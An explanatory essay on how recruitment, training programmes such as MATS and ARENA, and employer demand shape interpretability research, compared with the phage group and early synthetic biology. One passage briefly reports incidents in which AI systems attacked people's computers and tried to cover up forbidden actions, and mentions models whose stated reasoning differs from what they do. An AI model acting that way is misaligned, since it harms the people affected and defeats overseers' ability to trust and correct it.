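# How recruitment, courses and mentors shape interpretability research

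## Interpretability research and the routes into it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The field is small and young, and many of its researchers came from software engineering, physics or mathematics through a few short courses and mentorship programmes. This raises the question of whether the field would work on different problems if different people had entered it, or if the same people had had different teachers.

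### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, each layer has two steps. The first, attention, copies information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The second, built from simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Many newcomers still practise on GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers and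 uses 768 numbers for each position.

During training, an algorithm adjusted millions or billions of internal settings, called weights, until the network's predictions improved. No programmer wrote the rules the network follows to process text. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, differ with every text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all the weights and activations, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

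Researchers usually look for features, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) define in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as the units of a network's representations that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". Many single neurons, the obvious candidates for such units, respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent far more features if it tolerates some interference between them.

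A toy model shows when a network benefits from representing more features than its layer has dimensions. The model compresses a list of feature values *x* into a narrower layer, *h = Wx*, then reconstructs the list as *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses *W* and *b* to minimise the sum of *aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²*, where *aᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. With five features and a two-dimensional layer, the network represents only the most important features when all five are often active. As the features become rarer, it represents more of them, because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere with each other.

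Researchers still disagree about how well this picture fits large models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), describes recent work in which the start-up Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model and saw its prediction error rise by only 2.9%. Goodfire also found that most neurons fire in one kind of context and for one reason. If that holds generally, single neurons are a better starting point than most of the field had assumed.

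Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recur throughout the literature. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or no based on the total. A researcher might train one on activations from true and false statements to see whether the network distinguishes them. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set. Researchers use SAEs to try to undo superposition, and they name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

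Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a model's answer. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of Italy is" and on "The capital of France is", copies some activations from the French run into the Italian one, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Repeating this across layers and positions narrows down which components carry the information. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task.

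An ordinary day consists mostly of short experiments of this sort. The researcher writes a few lines of Python, runs a freely downloadable model on a few dozen prompts, plots the activations and looks for a pattern. In one beginner's exercise, the researcher collects activations for 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, subtracts the sad average from the happy one, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes, to see whether the text becomes more cheerful. A new plot may appear every few minutes, but a researcher may be halfway through a project before having a definite hypothesis to test. Trying to prove that hypothesis wrong is slower work. Little of this needs as much computing power as training a large model, which is one reason people without a laboratory's support can begin.

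Researchers agree less about what the experiments should achieve. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the mechanisms inside a network that produce its outputs, began with an ambitious goal. The 2021 paper that set out the approach for transformers, which testingthewaters quotes, compared the work to a programmer turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Bereska and Gavves likewise describe the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Other researchers apply the label to almost any careful study of a model's internals. The practical hope is more widely shared. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for example, wants its interpretability team to catch cases in which a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

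### The usual route and the size of the field

The usual route begins with a month or so of self-study, in which newcomers code a small transformer and learn to probe and patch it. Many use materials from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a coding course that takes four to five weeks when taught. A research fellowship comes next, and MATS, founded in 2021, is among the best known. It offers 12 weeks of work on a project under an established mentor, and about three quarters of its fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2026). Experience of machine learning helps but is not required; the programme lists mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies among the backgrounds of successful fellows. After the fellowship, people move to a company laboratory, a non-profit, a start-up or a doctorate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*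 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from a range of such places, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, small research organisations such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University.

Nobody has a proper census of interpretability researchers. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, estimated that organisations known for AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 of them in technical research. Organisations devoted mainly to interpretability accounted for roughly 120, a third of them at Anthropic. These figures are probably low, because the count omitted people who study safety at institutions not known for it and put Google DeepMind, which has its own interpretability team, in a different category. In the same month, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, described growth in mechanistic interpretability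 from a handful of people to potentially hundreds within five years. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A fair guess for interpretability is therefore several hundred people at most, with a wide margin of error.

In a field of that size, a single programme can supply a large share of the workforce. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. That is roughly 400 people, equivalent to over a third of the 1,100 counted in the field. The true share is uncertain because the MATS figure includes security jobs and the count missed many workplaces, but even half that share would be large. A spring 2026 estimate is that AI safety fellowships will produce between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about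 twice as many as the earlier count found in the whole field. Employers can therefore be very selective, and their hiring criteria can matter a great deal.

### Selection, training and demand

A field's research agenda here means how its people, papers and projects are distributed across the questions it could study. Saying that recruitment shaped the agenda means that they would have been distributed differently if the field had had other entrants or other teachers, but the same employers, money and results. Three kinds of cause need to be distinguished.

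A selection effect comes from who gets into the field. If physicists like small idealised systems and programmers like taking finished software apart, a field that admits many of each may do a lot of both kinds of work, whatever its courses teach. A training effect comes from what newcomers learn and from whom. Someone who has spent a month patching activations in GPT-2 Small has a skill that suits some questions and is useless for others, and a mentor's list of project ideas narrows the choice further. A demand effect comes from employers who need a problem solved, funders who pay for one line of work, or a striking result that many researchers want to extend.

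The three make different predictions.

| Observation | If selection dominates | If training dominates | If demand dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of different backgrounds take the same course | Their later questions differ by background | Their later questions are alike | Their later questions are alike |
| People of the same background take different courses | Their later questions are alike | Their later questions differ by course and mentor | Their later questions are alike |
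| The agenda changes | Newcomers change it; veterans carry on as before | Newcomers change it, following their teachers | Veterans and newcomers move together |
| What comes just before the change | New admission criteria | A new syllabus or new mentors | A new result, an incident or new money |

A recent case fits the last column. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had turned away from its long-term effort to break models into components and explain how these interact. Over the past year the team had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons lie largely outside the team. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output will catch less. Incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers, or tried to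 cover up forbidden actions, have also created a need for investigators who can trace the cause. A year is also a short time for new recruits to change a team's direction. Still, such announcements are unlikely to reveal selection effects, because researchers seldom name their own schooling as the cause of their interests.

The shared course, in the first row of the table, is the cleanest test, but it is harder to run than it looks because newcomers are not assigned to teachers at random. Applicants to MATS choose which mentors to apply to, and the coding tests, work tests and interviews they face depend on that choice. If physicists and programmers then work on different things, the reason may be that they applied to different mentors or that different mentors chose them. A better comparison would take applicants with the same first choice of mentor and look at those who ended up with someone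 else because there weren't enough places.

Fellows often work on a problem that their mentor helped to choose, so the influence of their background may stay hidden until they can pick their own. For example, the residency that Anthropic (2026) opened in November to professors, founders and senior engineers requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic values the ability to frame a research agenda, yet residents will work on problems that its researchers have outlined. The first project after the placement, and even more so the second, is therefore likely to show more of what a former physicist brings to the field.

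Comparing entrants with one another cannot reveal the effect of a requirement they all had to meet. If every programme required fluent Python, for example, everyone in the field would be a programmer. A survey would then find no link between programming background and choice of research questions, even if the requirement had shaped the whole field. Detecting such an effect requires comparing entrants with applicants the programmes rejected, a neighbouring community with a different intake, or researchers in another science.

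### Biology as a comparison

Biology offers two well-documented cases in which outsiders with a recognisable training arrived in numbers: the physicists of the phage group, who took up bacterial viruses around 1940, and the engineers who launched synthetic biology around 2000. Both groups can be compared with biologists who studied living things in other ways during the same years. The older case also shows which of the questions the physicists passed over later turned out to matter, and who took them up. Biology is worth comparing with interpretability because the same suspicion, that a science came to ask the questions its recruits were equipped to answer, can be tested there against decades of evidence. Interpretability researchers also borrow from biology, as when Bereska and Gavves liken features to cells, the basic units of organisms, but such metaphors are a weak reason for the comparison.

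The analogy has two serious limits. The first is that the field is young. Historians can follow the physicists of the 1940s through whole careers, whereas the study of circuits in transformers is about five years old. Few people who entered through MATS have had time to change direction more than once, and a question neglected since 2021 may still be taken up. Evidence from so short a period can show what newcomers do first, but it can show little about where a generation will end up.

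The other limit is that a few companies have so much influence. On the 2025 count, Anthropic and Goodfire together employed more than half of the people at organisations devoted to interpretability, and Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. With so few employers, one management decision can redirect much of the research within months, and demand effects will tend to outweigh the other two. The same companies also own the objects of study. Any laboratory could grow a bacterial virus, but the strongest language models are private property. Freely downloadable models only partly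 solve this problem. As testingthewaters points out about Goodfire's work on neurons, outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to models whose designs the companies keep secret.

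## Physicists who entered biology through bacterial viruses

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. They are cheap and quick to study. About half an hour after one particle infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles. From about 1940, Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, gathered a loose network of researchers who used phages to study heredity. This phage group had a summer course with an entrance test, and its members agreed to work on a short list of viruses.

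### From quantum mechanics to phage

Delbrück began in astronomy, moved to quantum mechanics at Göttingen and took his doctorate in 1930 with a calculation of the bond between two lithium atoms. Chemistry had not attracted him, and he never learned it as a student, according to the memoir by Hayes (1993), *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. In 1931 a fellowship took him to Copenhagen, where Niels Bohr was trying to extend an idea from atomic physics to biology. Physicists can describe light as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr wondered whether a similar limit applied to living things, so that an observer could learn where an animal's molecules are or how the animal behaves, but not both. Delbrück found the idea intriguing but also annoying, because Bohr did not know enough biology, and Delbrück decided to learn some himself.

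Max Delbrück took a job in Berlin in 1932 as theoretical assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner because her institute was near the one for biology. There he met the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and Karl Zimmer, who studied radiation. In 1935 the three published a paper on what mutations caused by radiation implied about the gene. Delbrück, who contributed the theory, argued that a mutation is an atom's jump to a new position in the gene. He thought genes were remarkably stable because each atom sits in an energy well and needs a large jolt of energy to leave it.

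In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn the genetics of the fruit fly, but found its jargon too difficult to master in a reasonable time. Emory Ellis, who normally worked on tumours in mice, showed him phages instead. When a few phages land on a layer of bacteria, the descendants of each one clear a small visible hole, called a plaque, so researchers can count the viruses by counting plaques. Delbrück was delighted to find simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and joined Ellis at once. Phage was partly a physicist's choice, but the geneticist Hermann Muller had proposed it as the simplest model of the gene in 1922, and Ellis had set up the experiments before any physicist arrived.

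Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made Delbrück's model of the gene famous in his short 1944 book *What Is Life?* Hayes credits the book with drawing many physicists into biology, some of them hoping to discover new laws of physics there. But the book does not mention phages at all, as Chisholm (2014) notes in *Deep Reads*. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, reports the historian Edward Yoxen's view that its first readers thought it was mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that scientists only later read it as predicting a genetic code. Olby could name only two molecular biologists, Delbrück and Gunther Stent, who seem to have come in search of new physical laws. James Watson, who had trained in biology, recalled being drawn by the legendary figure of Delbrück in its pages. The book probably did recruit people,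 but most of the testimony comes from memoirs written after the field had become famous.

### Seven viruses and a summer course

Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville from 1940 to 1947. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had trained in medicine and had tried unsuccessfully to become a physicist. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, joined them in 1943. The three men, of whom only Delbrück was a physicist, formed the core of the group and shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

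Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so when two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about biology or had studied different organisms. Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty. Researchers who joined it agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. These phages became a shared object of study for the field, much as GPT-2 Small has for newcomers to interpretability.

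The course began the next summer at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, with Delbrück as principal instructor for the first three years. It was open to biologists, biochemists and physicists, but the first applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The laboratory ran the course for 26 summers in a row and taught well over 400 students, from young postdoctoral researchers to Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist when he enrolled in 1947. Of some 130 people who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists.

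That is almost a quarter, a high yield for a summer course. Hayes concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed an interest these students already had. Nobody followed a similar group who did not attend, so the number can't be used to estimate how many would have taken up phage research anyway.

The admission test selected for ease with exponential growth, not for a degree in physics. Hayes reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the biological sciences as from the physical ones. Both groups then worked on the same viruses with the same methods, as we would expect if training shaped their research. However, the test had already excluded biologists who disliked mathematics, and people who disliked the work could leave afterwards. Selection and training would both have made the researchers more alike, and the records are not enough to separate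 the two effects cleanly.

### Why the bacteria survived

The group's best-known early experiment shows what mathematical training could add. When a researcher adds phage to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the cells die. Some hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. Félix d'Hérelle, one of the discoverers of phage, believed the virus induced the resistance. Others thought the resistant bacteria were mutants present before the virus arrived. The dispute had lasted for years because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus, and its survival was consistent with both explanations.

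To get around this, Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, exposing all of them to phage, and measuring how much the number of survivors varied between cultures. He wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a worked-out mathematical theory two weeks later. The result was Luria and Delbrück (1943), *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*.

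If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, independently of its relatives. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If cultures average 20 survivors, nearly all should have between about 11 and 29.

Now suppose that resistance comes from random mutation during growth, and that a mutant's descendants inherit it. A culture doubles until it holds *N* cells, and each cell has a small chance *μ* of mutating in each generation. The culture held *N*/2ᵍ cells *g* generations before the end, so about *μN*/2ᵍ of them mutated. Each of those mutants has 2ᵍ descendants by the end. The product is *μN* for every *g*, so early and late generations contribute equally to the average number of resistant cells.

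Earlier generations contribute more to the variance. The number of mutations in one generation is a Poisson variable with variance *μN*/2ᵍ. Each mutation counts 2ᵍ times at the end, so this variance is multiplied by the square of 2ᵍ and becomes *μN* × 2ᵍ. It doubles with each generation further back. Over 20 generations, the mean adds up to 20*μN* and the variance to about a million times *μN*, more than 50,000 times the mean.

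No real experiment would show so large a ratio, because mutations in the first few generations are so rare that a few dozen cultures will probably not include one. Luria and Delbrück compared the situation to a fair slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in and very occasionally pays a jackpot. They therefore also calculated the variance to expect from a limited number of cultures, leaving out mutations too early to be likely, and found that it was still far above the mean.

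The results matched the prediction. In the control, ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, as random sampling predicts. Samples from nine separately grown cultures had a mean of 26.8 and a variance of 1,217. One of the nine gave 3 colonies and another gave 125.

The fraction of cultures without survivors can be used to estimate how often the mutation happens. If cultures have *m* mutations on average, the Poisson distribution predicts that a fraction e⁻ᵐ of them will have none. In one series, 11 of 20 samples contained no resistant bacteria, which gives *m* = −ln 0.55, or about 0.6 mutations per culture. The true figure was higher, because Luria had tested only two fifths of each culture and could have missed resistant cells in the rest. For their own estimate, Luria and Delbrück used a series in which he had tested whole cultures. In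 that series, 29 of 87 cultures had no survivors, so *m* was 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so the rate was roughly three mutations per billion bacteria per division.

A second estimate, based on the average number of survivors, was about five times as high for the same series. Luria and Delbrück attributed the difference to an excess of early mutations, which leave many descendants and so raise the average without changing the number of cultures with no survivors. The cultures also varied more than their theory predicted. Neither discrepancy supports the rival hypothesis, which required much less variation.

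Physicists were well equipped to ask this question. Delbrück and Luria at first found that their counts differed from day to day, which a bacteriologist could reasonably have blamed on poor technique, but they realised that the variation was itself the result. However, the idea for the experiment came from Luria, the doctor, and others reached a similar conclusion without the statistics. In Paris in 1941, André Lwoff and Alice Audureau found that a bacterium's apparent adaptation to a new food came from chance mutation followed by selection. *The Contributions – and Collapse – of Lamarckian Heredity* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017) describes this as much the same finding two years earlier. Delbrück, the physicist, contributed a general method that also measured mutation rates far too low to study by looking at colonies.

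### Infections that do not kill

Luria and Delbrück checked that their resistant bacteria contained no trace of virus, and so were not lysogenic. A lysogenic bacterium carries a phage in a dormant form and passes it on to its descendants, some of which later burst and release virus particles. *Lysogenic Induction* explains that such a bacterium is also immune to the phage it carries. Because this immunity comes from an encounter with the virus, a phage that could lie dormant might have seriously confounded the fluctuation experiment.

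The phages in the treaty, T1 to T7, kill their hosts promptly. This suited the group's main method, because a plaque forms only where bacteria die, but it also meant that someone could study these phages for years without seeing a dormant infection. Delbrück doubted that such infections, known as lysogeny, existed. If a culture seemed to produce phage generation after generation, a sceptic could attribute this to ordinary virus particles that had contaminated the liquid or stuck to the cells. Loison and colleagues note that most microbiologists of the time shared his doubt, so it would be wrong to blame it on physics. But Delbrück's opinion carried unusual weight because so many phage researchers looked to him.

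Interest in the question continued at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman had studied lysogeny between the wars. They had argued that a bacterium could inherit the means of making a phage much as it inherits a gene. The Nazis deported both to Auschwitz in 1943. Lwoff, who had known Eugène Wollman since his own early twenties, took up their unfinished work in 1949.

Loison and colleagues show how little Lwoff resembled a member of the phage group. He had spent his career on single-celled animals, disliked statistics and preferred to watch individual cells under a microscope. He chose an unusually large bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*, and bought a micromanipulator with which he and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann could place a single cell in a tiny drop of liquid. Each time the cell divided, they moved one daughter to its own drop. They made sure the drops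 contained no free virus particles and continued for 19 generations, after which the bacteria could still produce phage. If the first cell had merely carried ordinary particles on its surface and shared them out, it would have needed one for each possible descendant, or 2¹⁹ = 524,288. That was impossible, so the bacteria had to be inheriting the ability internally.

Watching single cells also showed that a lysogenic bacterium releases phage by bursting, in less than a second, rather than by leaking it as it grows. In one set of experiments, a burst released about 72 particles on average. Several cells in a chain often burst together, which suggested that something in their surroundings had set them off. Lwoff returned to mass cultures with new collaborators to look for the trigger, and for a month every chemical they tried failed. Then, partly out of frustration, he put the bacteria under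 an ultraviolet lamp, and they burst and released phage.

Research on dormant phages recovered quickly after that. By 1951 Delbrück himself, with the physicist Jean Weigle, was publishing on lambda, a dormant phage that researchers had found in *E. coli* K-12, a different strain from the one named in the treaty. Lwoff denied that Delbrück's scepticism was a key reason he took up the problem. His stated reasons included finishing his earlier research and a 1948 conference in Paris, where Delbrück spoke on phage.

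It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay the phage group caused. Five years passed between the treaty and Lwoff's first experiments, and the war would have delayed the French for some of that time anyway. A few years at most seems a fair estimate. But Lwoff, who solved the problem, had different training from the phage group, worked on a different organism and drew on a different intellectual tradition, as one would expect if the people a field recruits affect the questions it takes up.

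### The reception of DNA

A second neglected question, what a gene is, was closer to the group's stated aims. In 1943 Delbrück was among the first people to hear a good answer. Oswald Avery, a bacteriologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, had found that an extract from one type of pneumonia bacterium could permanently give another type the ability to make a protective capsule. He and his colleagues had purified the extract until it was almost entirely DNA and they could detect no protein in it. Avery described the work in a letter dated 17 May 1943 to his brother Roy, who taught at Vanderbilt and showed the letter to Delbrück. The journal *Genetics* received the paper on the fluctuation experiment on 29 May.

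According to Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbruck* (2016), Delbrück did nothing afterwards and did not test whether his own viruses used DNA. Hayes, more kindly, adds that both Delbrück and Luria were very interested, visited Avery and admired him. The accounts are compatible, since their interest did not lead to experiments.

There were reasonable grounds for caution. The effect concerned one trait in one species. Most chemists thought that DNA merely repeated the same four units and so could not carry much information. A trace of protein might have escaped detection. Luria also had a theory that required the genetic material of phage to contain little DNA. But Hayes thinks the most important reason was that the problem looked biochemical. Luria later said that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably in part unconsciously, and had not cared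 much whether genes were protein or nucleic acid. They wanted to know how a gene behaved, which they could study for a long time by counting plaques.

A shortage of chemists among the phage group's recruits may not explain why the group ignored Avery's 1944 paper, since classical geneticists, few of whom were physicists, largely ignored it too. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, followed the paper through the citations, reviews and textbooks of the next decade. Avery had published in a medical journal, his summary did not contain the word "gene", and neither of the main abstracting services indexed the paper under genetics. Poor circulation may explain why the geneticists ignored the result, but it doesn't explain why the phage group did, because the group knew of it before publication.

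The scientist who changed direction because of Avery's work was a biochemist, Erwin Chargaff of Columbia University. He took up the chemistry of nucleic acids and showed that the proportions of the four units differ between species, so DNA was not the monotonous molecule it had been thought to be. He also found that the units within each of two pairs occur in nearly equal amounts, which later gave Watson and Francis Crick a vital clue to the structure of DNA. The divide in this case was therefore between people who could do nucleic acid chemistry and people who could not, and the second group included many biologists as well as the physicists.

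The group accepted DNA as the genetic material in 1952, when Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of phages with radioactive phosphorus and their protein with radioactive sulphur. Most of the protein stayed outside the infected bacterium, and the DNA went in. Hayes calls this experiment less rigorous than Avery's, and Wyatt is surprised that nobody objected that the DNA might be contaminated, since about a fifth of the protein remained with the bacteria. The most likely explanation for the difference in reception is that the phage group trusted results from its own members working on its own organism. Such trust is a benefit of sharing an experimental system, but here it also led the group to give good evidence from a pneumonia bacterium less weight than it deserved.

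### How the group grew, and who got the credit

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Mullins (1972) used the phage group to study how a new field forms. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises the general model that grew out of this work. A few people form a coherent group, and students gather around them in a cluster. As the students become successful themselves, one institution can no longer hold them all, and the cluster disperses. Most groups fail, and success depends on having a research programme.

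Delbrück's career fits this model well. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people, and the annual meetings at Cold Spring Harbor later drew hundreds. From 1947 his laboratory at Caltech was the centre of phage research, and visitors took its methods home to Paris, Copenhagen and Geneva. The model explains why a specialty survives better than why its members study the questions they do, because it takes the research programme as given. It does suggest that teaching helped the specialty grow, since without the phage course the field might have been limited to three talented people and a few admirers.

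Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, adds that physics gave the new biology authority as well as methods, a combination she calls "cognitive and political synergy". Delbrück's career offers some support for this. In 1946 Cold Spring Harbor, Caltech, Illinois and Manchester offered him senior posts, which Hayes attributes partly to his background as a theoretical physicist. But he was also the world's leading phage researcher by then, so we can't tell from the offers how much his physics background mattered by itself. The Rockefeller Foundation's support is better evidence, because the unsolicited fellowship that brought him to Caltech in 1937 came before he had worked on phage. This was a demand effect, since the foundation wanted physical scientists in biology and paid for one.

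Olby summarises a harsher account by the historian Pnina Abir-Am. In her account, physicists came from a high-status science and saw themselves as conquering a low-status one with instruments that only they were qualified to operate. Olby accepts that status played a part but does not accept that the conquest lacked biological ideas. The phage group's work supports him on this point, since it relied on dishes, pipettes and a statistical argument, and took its central concepts from genetics.

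Biochemists complained, more practically, that the standard history left them out. In 1968 a British working group under the crystallographer John Kendrew called for more money for molecular biology and described it as resting largely on physics, chemistry and mathematics. Members of the Biochemical Society were outraged. The society's committee, led by Hans Krebs, replied politely that biology at the molecular level was very much a part of biochemistry. One biochemist had described molecular biologists as practising biochemistry without a licence. Abir-Am's *The politics of macromolecules* treats the quarrel as a dispute over where authority in a scientific revolution comes from, though funding was also at stake.

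The biochemists had a strong factual case. They supplied the chromatography that Chargaff used, the study of enzymes, the methods for reading sequences and the radioactive tracers on which Hershey and Chase relied. Most of the founders were not physicists. By Olby's count, Delbrück, Crick and Maurice Wilkins had trained in physics, Rosalind Franklin and Linus Pauling in both physics and chemistry, Max Perutz in chemistry, Luria in medicine, and Watson, Jacques Monod and François Jacob in biology. Stent claimed that molecular biology came mainly from the phage group, but Kendrew immediately objected that it had a second origin in the British laboratories that worked out the structures of large molecules.

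Biochemists had blind spots too, and as a profession took little interest in what genes were made of. Most preferred to explain protein synthesis by a set of enzymes, and did not believe that a gene could act as a template. In 1953, the year of the double helix, two biochemists dismissed the gene as "essentially an abstract idea". If biology had recruited only biochemists, they would have worked on DNA sooner, but might well have been slower to ask how it carries instructions.

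### What the treaty was worth

Standardisation brought large gains because laboratories using the same viruses could learn from discrepancies between their results. In 1946 Delbrück and W. T. Bailey, and independently Hershey, found that two phages infecting the same cell can exchange hereditary traits. About ten years later Seymour Benzer used such exchanges to map the inside of a gene. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy (2024) credits the courses and their printed manuals with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world. After one summer, a newcomer could repeat and extend published experiments.

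The drawbacks are harder to measure because they consist of work that people did not do. Giuseppe Bertani, who studied lysogeny in those years, writes in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* that researchers in one specialty share a preferred material, a set of well-tried techniques and a standing list of unsolved problems. No one is clearly responsible for a question that fits none of these. Even work on the group's central problem suffered. Delbrück could count plaques to find how many phages went into a bacterium and how many came out, but in a 1946 lecture he admitted that he had failed to find a way of counting those inside. A. H. Doermann, his only recruit at Vanderbilt, solved the problem between 1949 and 1952 by breaking the cells open. He found no infectious particles for about the first 12 minutes after infection, an early sign that the virus comes apart inside the cell and that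 the cell assembles new ones from components.

Delbrück's later career offers a rough test of how much the organism mattered. In the early 1950s he left phage to study how living things sense their surroundings, using *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light. Much of his approach was the same: he chose a simple organism, used mathematical models and, from the 1960s, held summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which more than 100 people attended. This time the recruits were mainly physicists. The group made no major breakthrough in about 25 years. Hayes says in its defence that nobody else had explained the basic mechanism of sensation either. He also reports the suggestion that the group would have moved faster with more genetics and biochemistry at the start, since its early work produced many models but little strong experimental evidence for them. The fungus's sexual cycle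 took months, whereas phage experiments gave results overnight. One failure cannot settle whether the organism or the narrower intake was more to blame, but it shows that a gifted leader, a model organism and a summer school are not enough to guarantee a breakthrough.

For phage research, the benefits seem clearly to have outweighed the harms. The treaty and the course turned scattered and contradictory findings into a field within about a decade, but they also delayed work on dormant infection by a few years and slowed the response to DNA. The harm stayed small largely because the treaty bound so few people. Lwoff worked with a large soil bacterium, Avery with pneumonia bacteria and Chargaff with chromatography, and none of them needed Delbrück's approval to continue.

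## Engineers who entered biology through synthetic biology

iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, drew more than 30,000 participants in its first 15 years, many times more than the phage course ever taught. Synthetic biology took shape around 2000, when engineers and computer scientists proposed to build organisms from standard, interchangeable pieces of DNA. It is the closest biological precedent for interpretability, because several of its founders came from computing and newcomers learned their approach through a short practical programme.

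### A switch and an oscillator

Peccoud (2016), in *Synthetic Biology*, dates the discipline from two artificial gene networks that researchers described in 2000. Both have familiar counterparts in electronics. They worked in the bacterium *E. coli* and relied on repressors, proteins that switch genes off. The toggle switch has two genes that repress each other. One stays on and the other off until a signal flips them, so the cell stores one bit. The repressilator has three genes in a ring, each repressing the next, and the levels of their proteins rise and fall in turn.

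A little algebra shows what the engineers' training could add. Let *u* and *v* be the amounts of the two repressors in a toggle switch. The cell makes each one more slowly when there is more of the other, and loses each in proportion to the amount present:

*du/dt = α/(1 + vⁿ) − u*  and  *dv/dt = α/(1 + uⁿ) − v*

Here *α* is the maximum rate of production and *n* measures how sharply repression sets in. The amounts stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. If *n* = 1, this requires *u + uv = α* and *v + uv = α*, so *u* must equal *v*. The cell then has only one resting state, so it cannot store information.

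If *n* = 2, as when repressors act in pairs, subtracting one condition from the other gives *(u − v)(1 − uv) = 0*. Either the amounts are equal, or their product is 1 and their sum is *α*, which is possible for two different positive numbers only if *α* is greater than 2. With *α* = 10, they are about 9.9 and 0.1, and either repressor can be the abundant one. The state with equal amounts still exists, but any slight imbalance moves the cell away from it. A designer can therefore work out, before building any DNA, that the switch needs strong genes and repressors that act cooperatively.

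### What the engineers borrowed from electronics

Drew Endy, an engineer at MIT, was struck by how long it took to build biological systems. In *Foundations for engineering biology* (2005), he pointed out that two of the world's best biophysicists had needed at least a year to build the repressilator, while a competent electrical engineering student could build many electronic versions in an hour. Perhaps biology was too complex, or too poorly understood, to engineer reliably. Endy adopted another explanation from the computer engineer Tom Knight, that biology "remains complex because we have never made it simple". He thought the only way to find out whether it could be made simple was to try.

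Knight had already designed a standard connector, the BioBrick, in 2003. *BioMaster* explains that every BioBrick part begins and ends with fixed DNA sequences that particular enzymes recognise. The enzymes cut two parts so that their ends stick together, and the join forms a sequence that the same enzymes no longer cut. The combined part still has the standard sequences at its outer ends, so a researcher can attach a third part in the same way. MIT hosted a public catalogue, the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, that anyone could contribute to. Robbins connects this openness to the founders' past in software, where programmers were used to sharing code.

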